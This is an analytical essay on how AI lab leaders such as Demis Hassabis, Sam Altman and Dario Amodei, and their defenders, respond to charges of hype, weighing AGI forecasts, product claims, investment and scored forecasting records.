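# How AI lab leaders and their defenders answer charges of hype

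## What the labs are accused of, and what an answer must show

Hype about AI is a public claim that is stronger than the evidence for it, usually one that benefits the speaker or the speaker's company. Critics direct the charge of hype at the labs (the companies that build the most capable AI models), and above all at the executives and senior researchers who speak for them. The charge has grown louder since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. It covers four separate accusations: that the labs oversell their current products, that they have no grounds for their predictions of when much more capable AI will arrive, that their promises have inflated investment, and that their warnings about AI's dangers are advertising. Evidence that rebuts one of these accusations mostly doesn't rebut the other three.

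The labs' best-known voices are Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI; and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become the unit's chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations. Hassabis wrote to staff at the time that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all mental tasks, was close. Altman and Hassabis admit to some hype in the field but reject the rest of the charge. Lab leaders also have defenders outside the labs, such as the technology columnist Casey Newton, whose December 2024 essay against AI sceptics started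 a dispute of its own.

### Hype, error, optimism and lying

The philosopher Kristen Intemann, in *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, treats hype as a fault in communication, distinct from misconduct in research. Someone hypes a technology by exaggerating its benefits, or the evidence for them, so that listeners overlook risks or draw conclusions the evidence does not support. People can do this without intending to deceive or saying anything false, simply by leaving out an inconvenient result. Intemann accepts that some exaggeration is unavoidable, because investors and legislators want predictions and any prediction goes beyond the data. Whether an exaggeration goes too far depends on how much harm a mistake would do and on the audience, since experts reading a grant proposal can discount its promises but the public mostly can't.

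Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, applies a stricter test, counting as hype any claim about performance or capability that lacks support from reproducible experiments or rigorous theory. By that test, almost any predicted date for AGI is hype, because no experiment can yet establish one. Intemann's account allows forecasts that speakers present as forecasts, and it seems the fairer standard for judging a company.

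A forecast can be badly wrong and still be honest. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recounts that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The researchers were wrong by decades, but they answered from what they knew and had nothing to sell with their forecasts.

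Optimism is harder to separate from hype. In *The AI Illusion*, the speech researcher Roberto Pieraccini (2026) recalls that in the 1990s he and many colleagues sincerely believed natural spoken dialogue with machines was a few years away, and that they kept saying so every year for decades. The belief was only optimism, but once companies raised money and launched products based on it, the public promise was also hype. Pieraccini admits to some embarrassment at having helped make that promise.

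A false claim is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. Shaukat Shamim, founder of the startup YouPlus, told investors that the company had built AI software to analyse online video when people were doing the work by hand. Shamim also gave them fabricated financial documents. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Startup Founder Gets 30 Months for Defrauding Investors* (2025) reports that the fraud raised about $6.4 million. Lawyers call selling AI that doesn't exist "AI-washing", and Nisli (2026) says a founder's optimism becomes securities fraud at the point of fabrication.

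In 2017 Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips for self-driving cars, said the industry could realise the vision of such cars "right now". Prototypes existed, so the claim was not a fabrication, but a few prototypes were poor evidence for "right now". Self-driving cars did eventually arrive, and some of the labs' most consistent critics now describe them as safer than human drivers, but Huang's claim about the timing was still clearly hype.

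Some critics think accuracy is the wrong thing to argue about. Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, holds that hype does harm by concentrating money and power in the AI industry and taking decisions about AI out of democratic hands, whether or not its claims are accurate. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* argues that calling something hype is essentially a technical claim about what a tool can do, and that the word can hide political or economic disputes. Both have a point. A lab could prove every one of its claims without answering Green's objection. But the labs' answers are nearly all about accuracy, so they should be tested on that.

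### Overselling today's products

Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, attack the industry's claims in their book *The AI Con*. Bender said in KQED's autumn 2025 podcast *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that the technology "doesn't do what it's being sold to do".

Bender describes a language model, the core of a chatbot, as a system for modelling which bits of words go with which others. The argument behind this charge is that people are used to meeting words and meaning together, so fluent output persuades them that something behind it understands. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) adds that companies strengthen this impression by choosing verbs such as "think" and "reason", which lead audiences to infer abilities the systems may not have.

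Testing whether a product works does not require settling what a model understands. To rebut Bender's charge, a lab would need a trial in which people with no stake in the outcome give the product the jobs its maker advertises and count the successes. Labs more often cite scores on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks used to compare models, but these are weaker evidence that a product works than they appear to be. Thais objects to announcing that a model understands language when it has only scored well on a multiple-choice test, and cites an older case in which a model did well on a test of argument by exploiting statistical cues in the questions. Even an honest score measures only the model, not the product built around it that customers buy. Narayanan says in his slides on *AI as Normal Technology* that evaluating models does not establish whether products are useful.

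Late in 2025 The Verge, a technology news site, tested Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, in the right way, by making the same requests that people make in Microsoft's advertisements. Windows Central's *Microsoft AI CEO pushes back against critics after recent Windows AI backlash* reports that Copilot could not carry out most of them smoothly. It got the location of a cave in Mexico wrong. PC Gamer's *Microsoft's head of AI doesn't understand why people don't like AI* notes that the reporter could also make Copilot place the cave in New Jersey by adding "new-jersey" to the name of the image file.

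On 19 November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, posted a reply to the "cynics". He had grown up playing Snake on a Nokia phone and found it "mindblowing" that anyone could be unimpressed by a machine that converses fluently and generates any image or video. This is a fair answer to people who call AI underwhelming, and the progress he describes is real. But it does not answer The Verge, which found that Copilot did not do what the advertisements showed. To answer that finding, Microsoft would need to get Copilot to do those things.

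Bender objects in advance to another common reply, that the next version will fix the problem. She calls such replies "citations to the future" and compares them to excusing a car's 35 miles to the gallon because a later model will get 50. The comparison works against anyone selling a product today, but not against someone openly making a forecast, which needs a different test.

### Dates for AGI

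Max Read, a journalist who writes a newsletter on technology and politics, argued in early 2025 that AI insiders had been whispering about imminent breakthroughs for years and that even the smartest of them "don't have much credibility when it comes to timelines". His deeper objection is to the term AGI, which has no agreed test and which people use for anything from a superhuman machine to a decent office assistant. One of the few definitions anybody could verify was in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under that contract, according to reporting by The Information that Read cites, AGI would be achieved when OpenAI had systems capable of earning its earliest investors the maximum profit due to them, about $100 billion.

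A prediction of when something will happen can't be proven wrong if there is no agreed test for whether it has happened. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) builds a theory on this. It distinguishes ordinary hype, which surrounds a product and fades when the product disappoints, from "deep hype", which concerns the transformation of civilisation at some undefined point in the future. Nobody can check such a claim now, so the excitement and investment can continue for a long time.

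The way to rebut this charge is to score forecasts. Each forecast has to name an event, a date and a way to tell whether the event happened. Somebody has to record it beforehand and count the misses as well as the hits. Todd, who had been accused of believing the executives' hype, did a version of this in October 2026 for the previous 18 months. He found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Nearly everyone else had expected slower progress than occurred, including superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, Todd had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts. Models reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.

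That seriously weakens Read's remark about credibility, at least over short periods. It lends less support to predicted dates for AGI, because Todd could score only measures such as benchmarks and revenue. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor have stressed the gap between such measures and social change since April 2025, when they published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI matters, and by "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. But they expect social change to come more slowly than executives predict, because organisations and laws have to change too. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

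Another question is which tasks the forecasts cover. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI has advanced rapidly on tasks with easily checked answers, but see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended work. They had AI agents write research papers on AI, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the trial with newer models, and a run of acceptances would be better evidence for early AGI than another saturated benchmark.

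Forecasts by specialists who follow this closely still differ by more than a decade. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published in November, Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in 2027. Ege Erdil's median date for full automation of work was 2040. These are different events, so Read's complaint applies here too. But neither researcher thought the early date absurd. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

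### Investment raised on promises

Thais explains that funders want quick returns, so researchers seeking money have reason to exaggerate the speed and novelty of their work and to play down doubts about safety and reliability. In *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, Literary Hub's extract from their book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna trace this habit to the field's founders, who made large claims on little evidence to win Cold War defence money. Today's boosters, they write, mainly chase market valuations.

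Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and blogger, has been making the financial case the longest. In August 2023 he began warning that generative AI, which produces text and images, might fail as a business because the companies all used similar methods and data, so none could keep a lead and price wars would wipe out profits. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published on 13 November, Marcus (2026) claims that this has happened and that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have never been demonstrably profitable apart from one subsidised quarter. He also concedes that the high valuations lasted much longer than he expected.

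Three days later, Marcus (2026) declared in *Game over, man?* that the bubble was finished, citing a sharp fall in technology shares. But share prices are poor evidence for either side. A fall can reverse, and high prices cannot rebut the charge that shares are overpriced.

Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's account they passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. These numbers show that people want the product, but not that revenue covers the cost of training and running the models. The source of the revenue also matters. Nvidia has financed some of the companies that buy its chips, and sales that depend on such financing are poor evidence of demand from outside the industry.

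### Danger as advertising

Lab leaders also warn that AI could do enormous harm, even end humanity. Bender and Hanna think these warnings are a sales pitch too. "Doomerism is another kind of AI hype," Bender told KQED. She argued that saying a system is so powerful that it will kill everyone is still saying that it is very powerful. On this view, optimists and doomers agree that AI is imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about whether it will turn out well. According to Inside Story's summary, the book adds that such talk draws attention away from present harms. Hanna's examples include deepfake pornography and automated decisions in choosing military targets.

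Intemann would call exaggerating a danger "alarmism" and treat it as a separate fault from hype, because it aims to produce caution rather than enthusiasm. The distinction is useful for medicines, but it fits AI less well if Bender and Hanna are right that the same warning can frighten a legislator and impress an investor.

A rebuttal has to address both motive and danger, which require different evidence. Evidence on motive includes whether the speakers gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell, whether they have made sacrifices because of those warnings, and whether people with no stake in the companies agree. Evidence on danger should come from tests and incidents that outsiders can examine. Showing that executives are sincere does not show that they are right about the risk, and they may be right even if their motives are selfish. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) write in *The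 men building AI want us to fear it* that Amodei, Altman and Musk may have selfish reasons for backing calls to slow AI down, but that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

### What a financial interest changes

All four accusations rely on the fact that lab leaders profit when people believe them. That fact cannot make a claim false, because whether AGI is near depends on the technology, not on who owns the shares.

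The interest does change how much a listener learns from hearing the claim. Testimony is evidence only to the extent that the speaker would have said something different if the facts were different. To use invented numbers, suppose a disinterested expert would say "AGI is near" with probability 0.8 if it were near and 0.2 if it were not. Hearing this multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so a listener who began at 50% should move to 80%. Now suppose an executive with a company to finance would say it with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.76 if it were not. The odds rise by a factor of only 1.25, and the same listener should move only to about 56%. By the same reasoning, an executive who admits to hype in the industry deserves more attention than one who denies it, because the executive had a reason not to admit it. Listeners should also discount the claims of critics who sell books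 and subscriptions based on their doubts, though these critics usually have far less money at stake.

The discount applies to a person's word, so it shrinks when the speaker points to something others can actually check, such as a product trial, a dated forecast or an audited account. Thais recalls that the Chinese technology company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark, to get better figures for its marketing. Outside researchers often lack the access needed to catch such cheating, so a score that a lab reports for its own model still rests partly on the lab's word.

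## Hassabis and Altman: admitting some hype, rejecting the rest

Demis Hassabis has complained about AI hype since at least the spring of 2024, usually while arguing that people underestimate AI. That spring he told the Financial Times that the billions pouring into the field had brought hype "and maybe some grifting", as in cryptocurrency. *Is AI the new crypto?* (Sloan, 2024) quotes him as adding that this "clouds the science and the research". The Decoder's *Deepmind chief doesn't see AI reaching its limits anytime soon* reports that in the same interview he called AI "not hyped enough" in one way and "too hyped" in another.

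He has repeated the answer many times since, with small changes. On Google DeepMind's podcast in August 2024, he blamed startups for claiming abilities that AI did not have, and venture capitalists for chasing "crazy ideas", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says AI is both overhyped and underhyped*. That October, shortly after sharing the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, he called AI "overhyped in the near term" and "still massively underrated in the long term" in Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI*. In 2025, after saying something similar at the AI Action Summit in Paris, he explained that he had meant to reject the idea of AI as a "silver bullet" for everything within a couple of years, according to Digitpatrox's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis says AI isn’t a ‘silver bullet’*. In December 2025, he warned of a bubble in startups.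 In January 2026, in a Davos interview covered by heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he objected to people using AGI as a marketing term.

His answer has three premises: today's AI can do less than people claim, startups and their investors make most of the excessive claims, and AI's long-term effect will be larger than most people expect. If all three hold, critics are right about some of the industry's sales talk but wrong about its big predictions, including his.

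### What today's systems can't do

When Hassabis admits to some hype, he usually cites specific limitations of current AI. According to *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, notes on the August 2024 episode, he conceded that current AI did not work as a digital assistant. In January 2026 he said that chatbots have a "goldfish brain", because what they look up during a session does not change the model and is gone afterwards.

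He also gave a numerical reason in 2025. If an AI's model of the world has a 1% error rate and the AI uses it to plan 50 to 100 steps ahead, he said, the errors compound until the result is close to a coin toss. The chance of getting through n steps without an error is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 60% after 50 steps, 50% after 69 and 37% after 100. This assumes that errors are independent and that the system never corrects them. An agent (a program that carries out many-step tasks by itself) can do better if it checks its own work.

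The premise was true when he said it, and The Verge's failed attempt to reproduce Microsoft's Copilot advertisements supports it. But the 2025 clarification made it a much weaker claim, since most people would agree that AI was not about to solve everything by 2027. By October 2026, Hassabis himself expected AGI in two to three years. If he is right, the people he was correcting in 2025 were only a year or two too early.

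### Who does the overselling

Hassabis's December 2025 remarks are his clearest attempt to say where the excess is. He told the mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry that startups that "basically haven't even got going yet" were raising huge first rounds of funding, the technology news site ITPro reports. Some were valued at tens of billions of dollars, which he doubted was sustainable. He said big technology companies were different because "a lot of real business" supported their valuations, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says some AI startups are wildly overpriced*.

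He has a point about the startups. A company with no product can sell only promises, and some founders, like the one at YouPlus, have sold inventions that did not exist. But large companies oversell too, as Microsoft did in its Copilot advertisements. In December 2023, Google promoted its Gemini model with a video in which the AI appeared to respond aloud, in real time, to a person's drawings and hand gestures. Google later acknowledged that its staff had given the model still images and typed prompts. Gemini is Google DeepMind's own model, so the video is a counterexample to any suggestion that the hype comes from somewhere else.

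Hassabis also risks little by blaming startups, since they compete with Google for staff, customers and attention, so his admission is weaker evidence than it looks. In the Financial Times interview he predicted that many of them would fail because they could not afford enough computing power, which Google has plenty of. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, made an admission that was riskier for Google at about the same time as the bubble remarks. When the BBC asked him about a possible collapse, he said that no company would be immune, "including us", as New Atlas (2025) reports.

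Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company he founded as an offshoot of DeepMind in 2021, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. Reid (2026) argues in *Only a Constellation of Stars* that it raised this money partly on his claim that it will "solve all disease". Isomorphic has scientists, software and drug candidates, unlike the empty shells he described to Fry, but it had not yet tested a drug in people when it raised the money.

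### Putting dates on the long term

The claim that AI is "overhyped now, underrated later" is hard to refute without dates. Hassabis has compared AI to the internet in the dot-com years, and GMX quotes his expectation of "a reckoning", after which "the things that are real will survive and flourish". Both a crash and continued growth would fit that account. "Underrated" is also relative to other people's expectations, and he rarely says whose expectations he means or what they are.

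His forecasts of AGI are much easier to check. He defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities ("And I mean all"), and he has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. AI's recent mathematical proofs would not meet Hassabis's standard, since he had already said in January that an AGI would have to come up with important new conjectures, not just solve existing ones.

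Hassabis has shortened his estimate of when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Burleigh (2025), in *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*, reports his mid-2025 estimate. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) covers his estimates from April to October 2026. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, describes the October interview with the Wall Street Journal in which he gave his shortest estimate so far.

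| When he spoke | Time to AGI | Years implied | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 50% chance within ten years | even odds by 2034 | The Decoder |
| June 2025 | five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Burleigh |
| January 2026 | five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 | heise online |
| April 2026 | very likely within five years | by 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| June 2026 | three to five years, give or take one | 2028 to 2032 | 澎湃新闻 |
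| October 2026 | two to three years | 2028 to 2029 | Kanchwala |

The classic sign of hype in a forecast is a date that stays the same distance away, as it did for Pieraccini's spoken-dialogue systems. By contrast, the late end of Hassabis's range moved seven years closer in nine months of 2026. He appears to be responding to evidence, and his earlier forecasts give him some credibility. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2023), he expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years", and they arrived.

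Hassabis has been less convincing about the consistency of his AGI timeline. DeepMind's founders described the company in 2010 as a 20-year project, which would put AGI at about 2030. In a 2026 podcast covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he said "we're pretty much on track" and that this assessment had not changed. But he has also given estimates later than 2030. In 2024 he gave only even odds of AGI by 2034, and in January 2026 his range began in 2031.

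Others doubt that Hassabis's dates fit his own account of what is missing. A sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, thought it remarkable that he called today's systems "still pretty far away" from inventing a game like Go and then immediately put AGI three to five years off. In January 2026 Hassabis listed continual learning, more efficient use of context and long-term planning among the breakthroughs still needed. His October date would be more persuasive if he had tied it to progress on that list.

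Hassabis also used to be the most cautious of the lab leaders. In 2025 TIME called his forecast of AGI in five to ten years "rather pessimistic" by industry standards, since Altman expected it within Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. The October forecast puts Hassabis close to Altman, so anyone who trusted Hassabis more for his caution now has to judge the forecast on its merits.

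### The galaxy and the cures

Hassabis's most extravagant prediction with a specific date came in a June 2025 interview with Wired. He said that if everything went well, AGI would bring a golden age in which "we travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy", and he thought this would "begin to happen in 2030". Headlines dropped the condition and the word "begin", so the version that spread was more extreme than what he said. Two months later, PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims* described him as "perhaps all too optimistic" for predicting change ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

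Even with that condition, Hassabis's date for the golden age was hype by any reasonable definition, even though he was himself complaining about other people's hype. In the Wired interview he also put AGI five to ten years away, so 2030 was the earliest year in his own range. For the golden age to begin then, AGI would have to arrive as early as he thought possible and transform society almost at once, and he offered no evidence that it would.

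Hassabis's promises of cures matter more, because he treats cures as the main reason to build AGI. In August 2026, he and Pichai wrote in a joint post, quoted in *Cure all disease* (2026), that it was time for AI "to prove its unequivocal value to the world" by helping to cure diseases like cancer. In saying so, they conceded that AI had not yet proved its value.

That month The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* described a backlash among researchers, including some admirers of Hassabis, such as the cardiologist Eric Topol, a self-described superfan. Amprazis (2026), in *Τελικά η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα θεραπεύσει τον καρκίνο;*, summarises Topol's objection that, after years of AI, medicine still has no cure for supposedly simpler conditions such as diabetes and Alzheimer's disease. Alzheimer's is hardly simple, and although the objection is a fair answer to claims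 that AI is already curing diseases, it is weaker against a forecast about the next ten years.

Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* makes a better case, because it explains what would hold AI back. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that earned Hassabis his Nobel Prize, predicts the shapes of proteins. It could learn from a huge, clean database that biologists had built over decades, its answer was always a 3D shape, and scientists already knew how to check that shape. Cancer is more than 200 diseases with no equivalent database, and a treatment might be anything from a pill to a living cell therapy. Measuring what is inside a tumour cell kills the cell, so researchers can't watch it evolve resistance to a drug. A cleverer AI could choose better experiments, but researchers would still have to run them on animals and people.

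Trials also take time that intelligence can't remove. In November 2026, in a video for Anthropic's stock market flotation, Dario Amodei predicted cures for cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness in less than ten years. Doctors commonly judge a cancer treatment by whether patients are still in remission after five years. For a trial to produce five-year results by late 2036, its last patients would have to start treatment by about 2031. So researchers would have to invent drugs for most of those 200 diseases, and get them through early safety tests, within about five years. Better biomarkers, meaning early biological signs that a treatment is working, could shorten the wait, but researchers would have to validate them against the same slow trials.

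Constantin (2026) reports in *Can AI cure cancer?* that the German politician and physician Karl Lauterbach was among the doctors who called Amodei's timeline impossible. In *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, Marcus (2026) compared Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, who went to prison for defrauding investors in a blood-testing company. That comparison goes too far, because Holmes lied about what her machines could already do, whereas Amodei made a forecast that he may well believe. He also admitted in 2026 that "by far the most accurate criticism" of AI companies is that they have not delivered on their big promises. But his forecast is still far stronger than the evidence for it, and he made it to people who were deciding whether to buy his company's shares.

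Hassabis has been a little more careful. In October 2026 he said the obstacles to curing cancer were "hard things, but not impossible things", and gave no year. Isomorphic planned to begin its first human trial by the end of 2026. Early trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, so even a success would be weak evidence that all disease can be cured. Reid counts 55 years of similar promises from respected institutions. None produced a cure for everything, but most produced useful, ordinary progress, and it is a reasonable guess that this one will do the same.

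### Altman's post of 20 January 2025

Sam Altman's best-known attack on hype targeted rumours about his own company. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, the second of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI employees then posted excited hints online. In mid-January the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen explained their excitement by suggesting that reasoning models could produce the data needed to train better ones, and that OpenAI might have reached the point where its AI could soon take over AI research. Some readers concluded that OpenAI had secretly built AGI.

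Noam Brown, one of the company's leading researchers, objected on Friday 17 January to "vague AI hype on social media" and said plenty of research problems remained unsolved. Two days later, Axios reported that a top company, possibly OpenAI, was about to announce agents that could do complex work at PhD level. It added that Altman would brief US officials privately on 30 January.

Altman replied to the rumours in a post on Monday, quoted in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025): "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." He said Twitter hype was "out of control again" and that people should cut their expectations a hundredfold.

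But Altman had helped raise those expectations. On 4 January he had posted a six-word story: "near the singularity; unclear which side." (The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI begins to improve itself beyond human control.) Days later he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", and that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. Nolan traces the rumours partly to teasers from OpenAI's staff. The charge is that Altman benefited from the excitement and disowned it only when it became embarrassing.

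The best defence is that the statements are consistent, because a company can know how to build something without having built it. Altman had also written that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Even 2,000 days is about five and a half years, so a reader who took that forecast literally would not have expected AGI in February. The denial was also specific, easy to check and true.

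That defence clears Altman of lying but not of hype, which on Intemann's account does not require a false statement. A joke about the singularity from the head of OpenAI can lead people to expect far more than the evidence supports. Altman's confidence that OpenAI knew how to build AGI is also in some tension with Brown's remark, less than two weeks later, about unsolved research problems. Both can be true only if OpenAI already knew how to solve the remaining problems, and Altman did not explain why anyone should believe that.

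OpenAI's next releases partly matched the rumours. On 23 January it launched Operator, an agent that could use a web browser, as a preview for subscribers paying $200 a month. On 2 February it launched deep research, which spends several minutes searching the web and writes a report with citations. Axios was right that agents were coming, but Operator was slow, often needed help, and was far less capable than a worker with a PhD.

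Altman's forecast about agents is difficult to score because "may" and "first" make it hard to prove wrong. In software it came true. Programmers gave agents more and more of their work during 2025, and in January 2026 Hassabis described Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as very successful. He had little reason to flatter a competitor's product, although Google owns a stake in Anthropic. Altman also wrote that agents might "materially change the output of companies" that year, but outside software there was little sign of this by December.

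### GPT-5

Altman raised expectations for GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after telling people to expect less. On the eve of its launch, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from Star Wars. At the launch, he said that using the model was like talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything".

GPT-5 was poorly received. Users quickly found that it miscounted letters and mislabelled maps. One chart in the launch presentation drew a taller bar for a score of 52.8% than for one of 69.1%. Many ChatGPT users were angry that OpenAI had removed the older model GPT-4o, which they found warmer. The company restored it for paying customers within days. Altman said a fault in the system that chose between models had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" on its first day.

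GPT-5 was still a better model than its predecessors. Part of the disappointment came from the name, which invited comparison with the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, even though OpenAI had already released much of the improvement in o1 and o3. But "PhD-level expert in anything" was a claim about the product on sale that day, and anyone could refute it in a few minutes. Hassabis, a competitor, rightly called such talk "nonsense" the following month, pointing out that a system with PhD-level abilities in some areas can still fail at school mathematics.

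A week after the launch, Altman told a group of reporters that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" parts of it. He also said that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and that AI was still the most important thing to happen in a very long time. This is almost word for word what Hassabis said, but it means more coming from Altman because he was calling investors overexcited while he needed some of them for a share sale, then under discussion, that would value OpenAI at about $500 billion.

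## The argument that critics keep underestimating AI

Defenders often answer a charge of hype by pointing to the record of the people who make it. They say critics have repeatedly predicted that AI would not soon do things that it then did, and have rarely made the opposite mistake. They conclude that the critics' present doubts deserve less weight. This argument can't prove any particular doubt wrong, but a listener could use it to judge which way to correct for the critics' past errors, and roughly how far.

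Casey Newton made a well-known version of this argument in December 2024, in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He divided AI's critics into outsiders, who mostly believe that "AI is fake and sucks", and people who work on the technology or study it, who believe that it is real and dangerous. He associated the outsiders' view with Gary Marcus, who had published examples of OpenAI's GPT-2 failing at arithmetic and GPT-3 failing at everyday reasoning. By 2023, GPT-4 got all of Marcus's prompts right.

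Newton also quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who described this as a cycle in 2022. In Alexander's account, a critic finds a trivial task that the newest AI fails and says the task requires true intelligence. A bigger model then does the task, and the critic finds a slightly harder one.

### What the critics had actually said

Marcus replied the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He wrote that Newton had credited him with the view that superintelligence might never arrive, even though he had told Newton by email that AGI would come, just not soon. He also argued that a technology can be dangerous without being impressive, because a model that is blind to facts is well suited to propaganda.

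Benjamin Riley's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* sorts the sceptics into eight groups, plus Marcus, who fits several of them. By Riley's account, only one group, which includes the journalist Ed Zitron, comes close to thinking AI is fake and sucks. Emily Bender's group thinks AI is powerful and harmful. Others object to chatbots in schools or to machine-made art, and most of those objections contain no forecast that could have turned out wrong.

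Riley's objection defeats Newton's division into two camps, but the track-record argument can still apply to individuals. Marcus is the obvious person to test it on because he makes forecasts. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, he listed the ones he thought had held up, including a 1998 warning that neural networks would struggle with abstract reasoning and a 2022 warning that adding data and computing power would stop yielding worthwhile gains. The one miss he admitted was that AI had beaten Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, sooner than he expected.

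Marcus has since been wrong about something more important. In his first reply to Newton, he wrote that he had often speculated that the rapid progress of 2019 to 2023 might slow down for five years. Progress sped up instead, at least on tasks with checkable answers. His narrower claim, that data and computing power alone would not be enough, has held up better. Much of the progress since then came from reasoning models, which companies also train by trial and error. But these are still large language models, which Marcus had considered a poor route to general intelligence.

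Marcus suspected that GPT-4 succeeded on his old prompts because companies had trained newer models on the exact examples he had published. If so, the models would still miss slight variations. His suspicion was reasonable, and giving models problems that nobody has ever solved is a clean way to test it.

### Forecasts that somebody scored

Stories about embarrassed critics can't establish that mistaken predictions about AI are mostly underestimates, because defenders choose which stories to tell. Scored forecasts are much better evidence. Most of the forecasters were not critics of the labs, but their forecasts show what well-informed outsiders expected.

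In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022. He published the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
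| Something Something v2 | recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters badly underestimated progress in mathematics. They had expected models to take four years, until 2025, to reach about 52% on MATH, but models made that progress in about one year. The forecasters slightly overestimated progress on the altered images, a test of reliability.

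The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise between June and October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various global risks. It scored their near-term predictions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). On four AI questions, three about benchmarks and one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had put the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores.

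After that, forecasters seem to have corrected for some of their earlier errors. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year, and more than 400 answered. The best model scored about 81% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming fixes, which was several points below the median forecast. But the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached about $30 billion, nearly double the median forecast.

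People with very short timelines made the opposite mistake more often. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, implied a SWE-bench score of 85% by the end of that August. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that month that the best model was at 75%. Expert opinion has also swung both ways. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, from 80,000 Hours, recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession" two months later.

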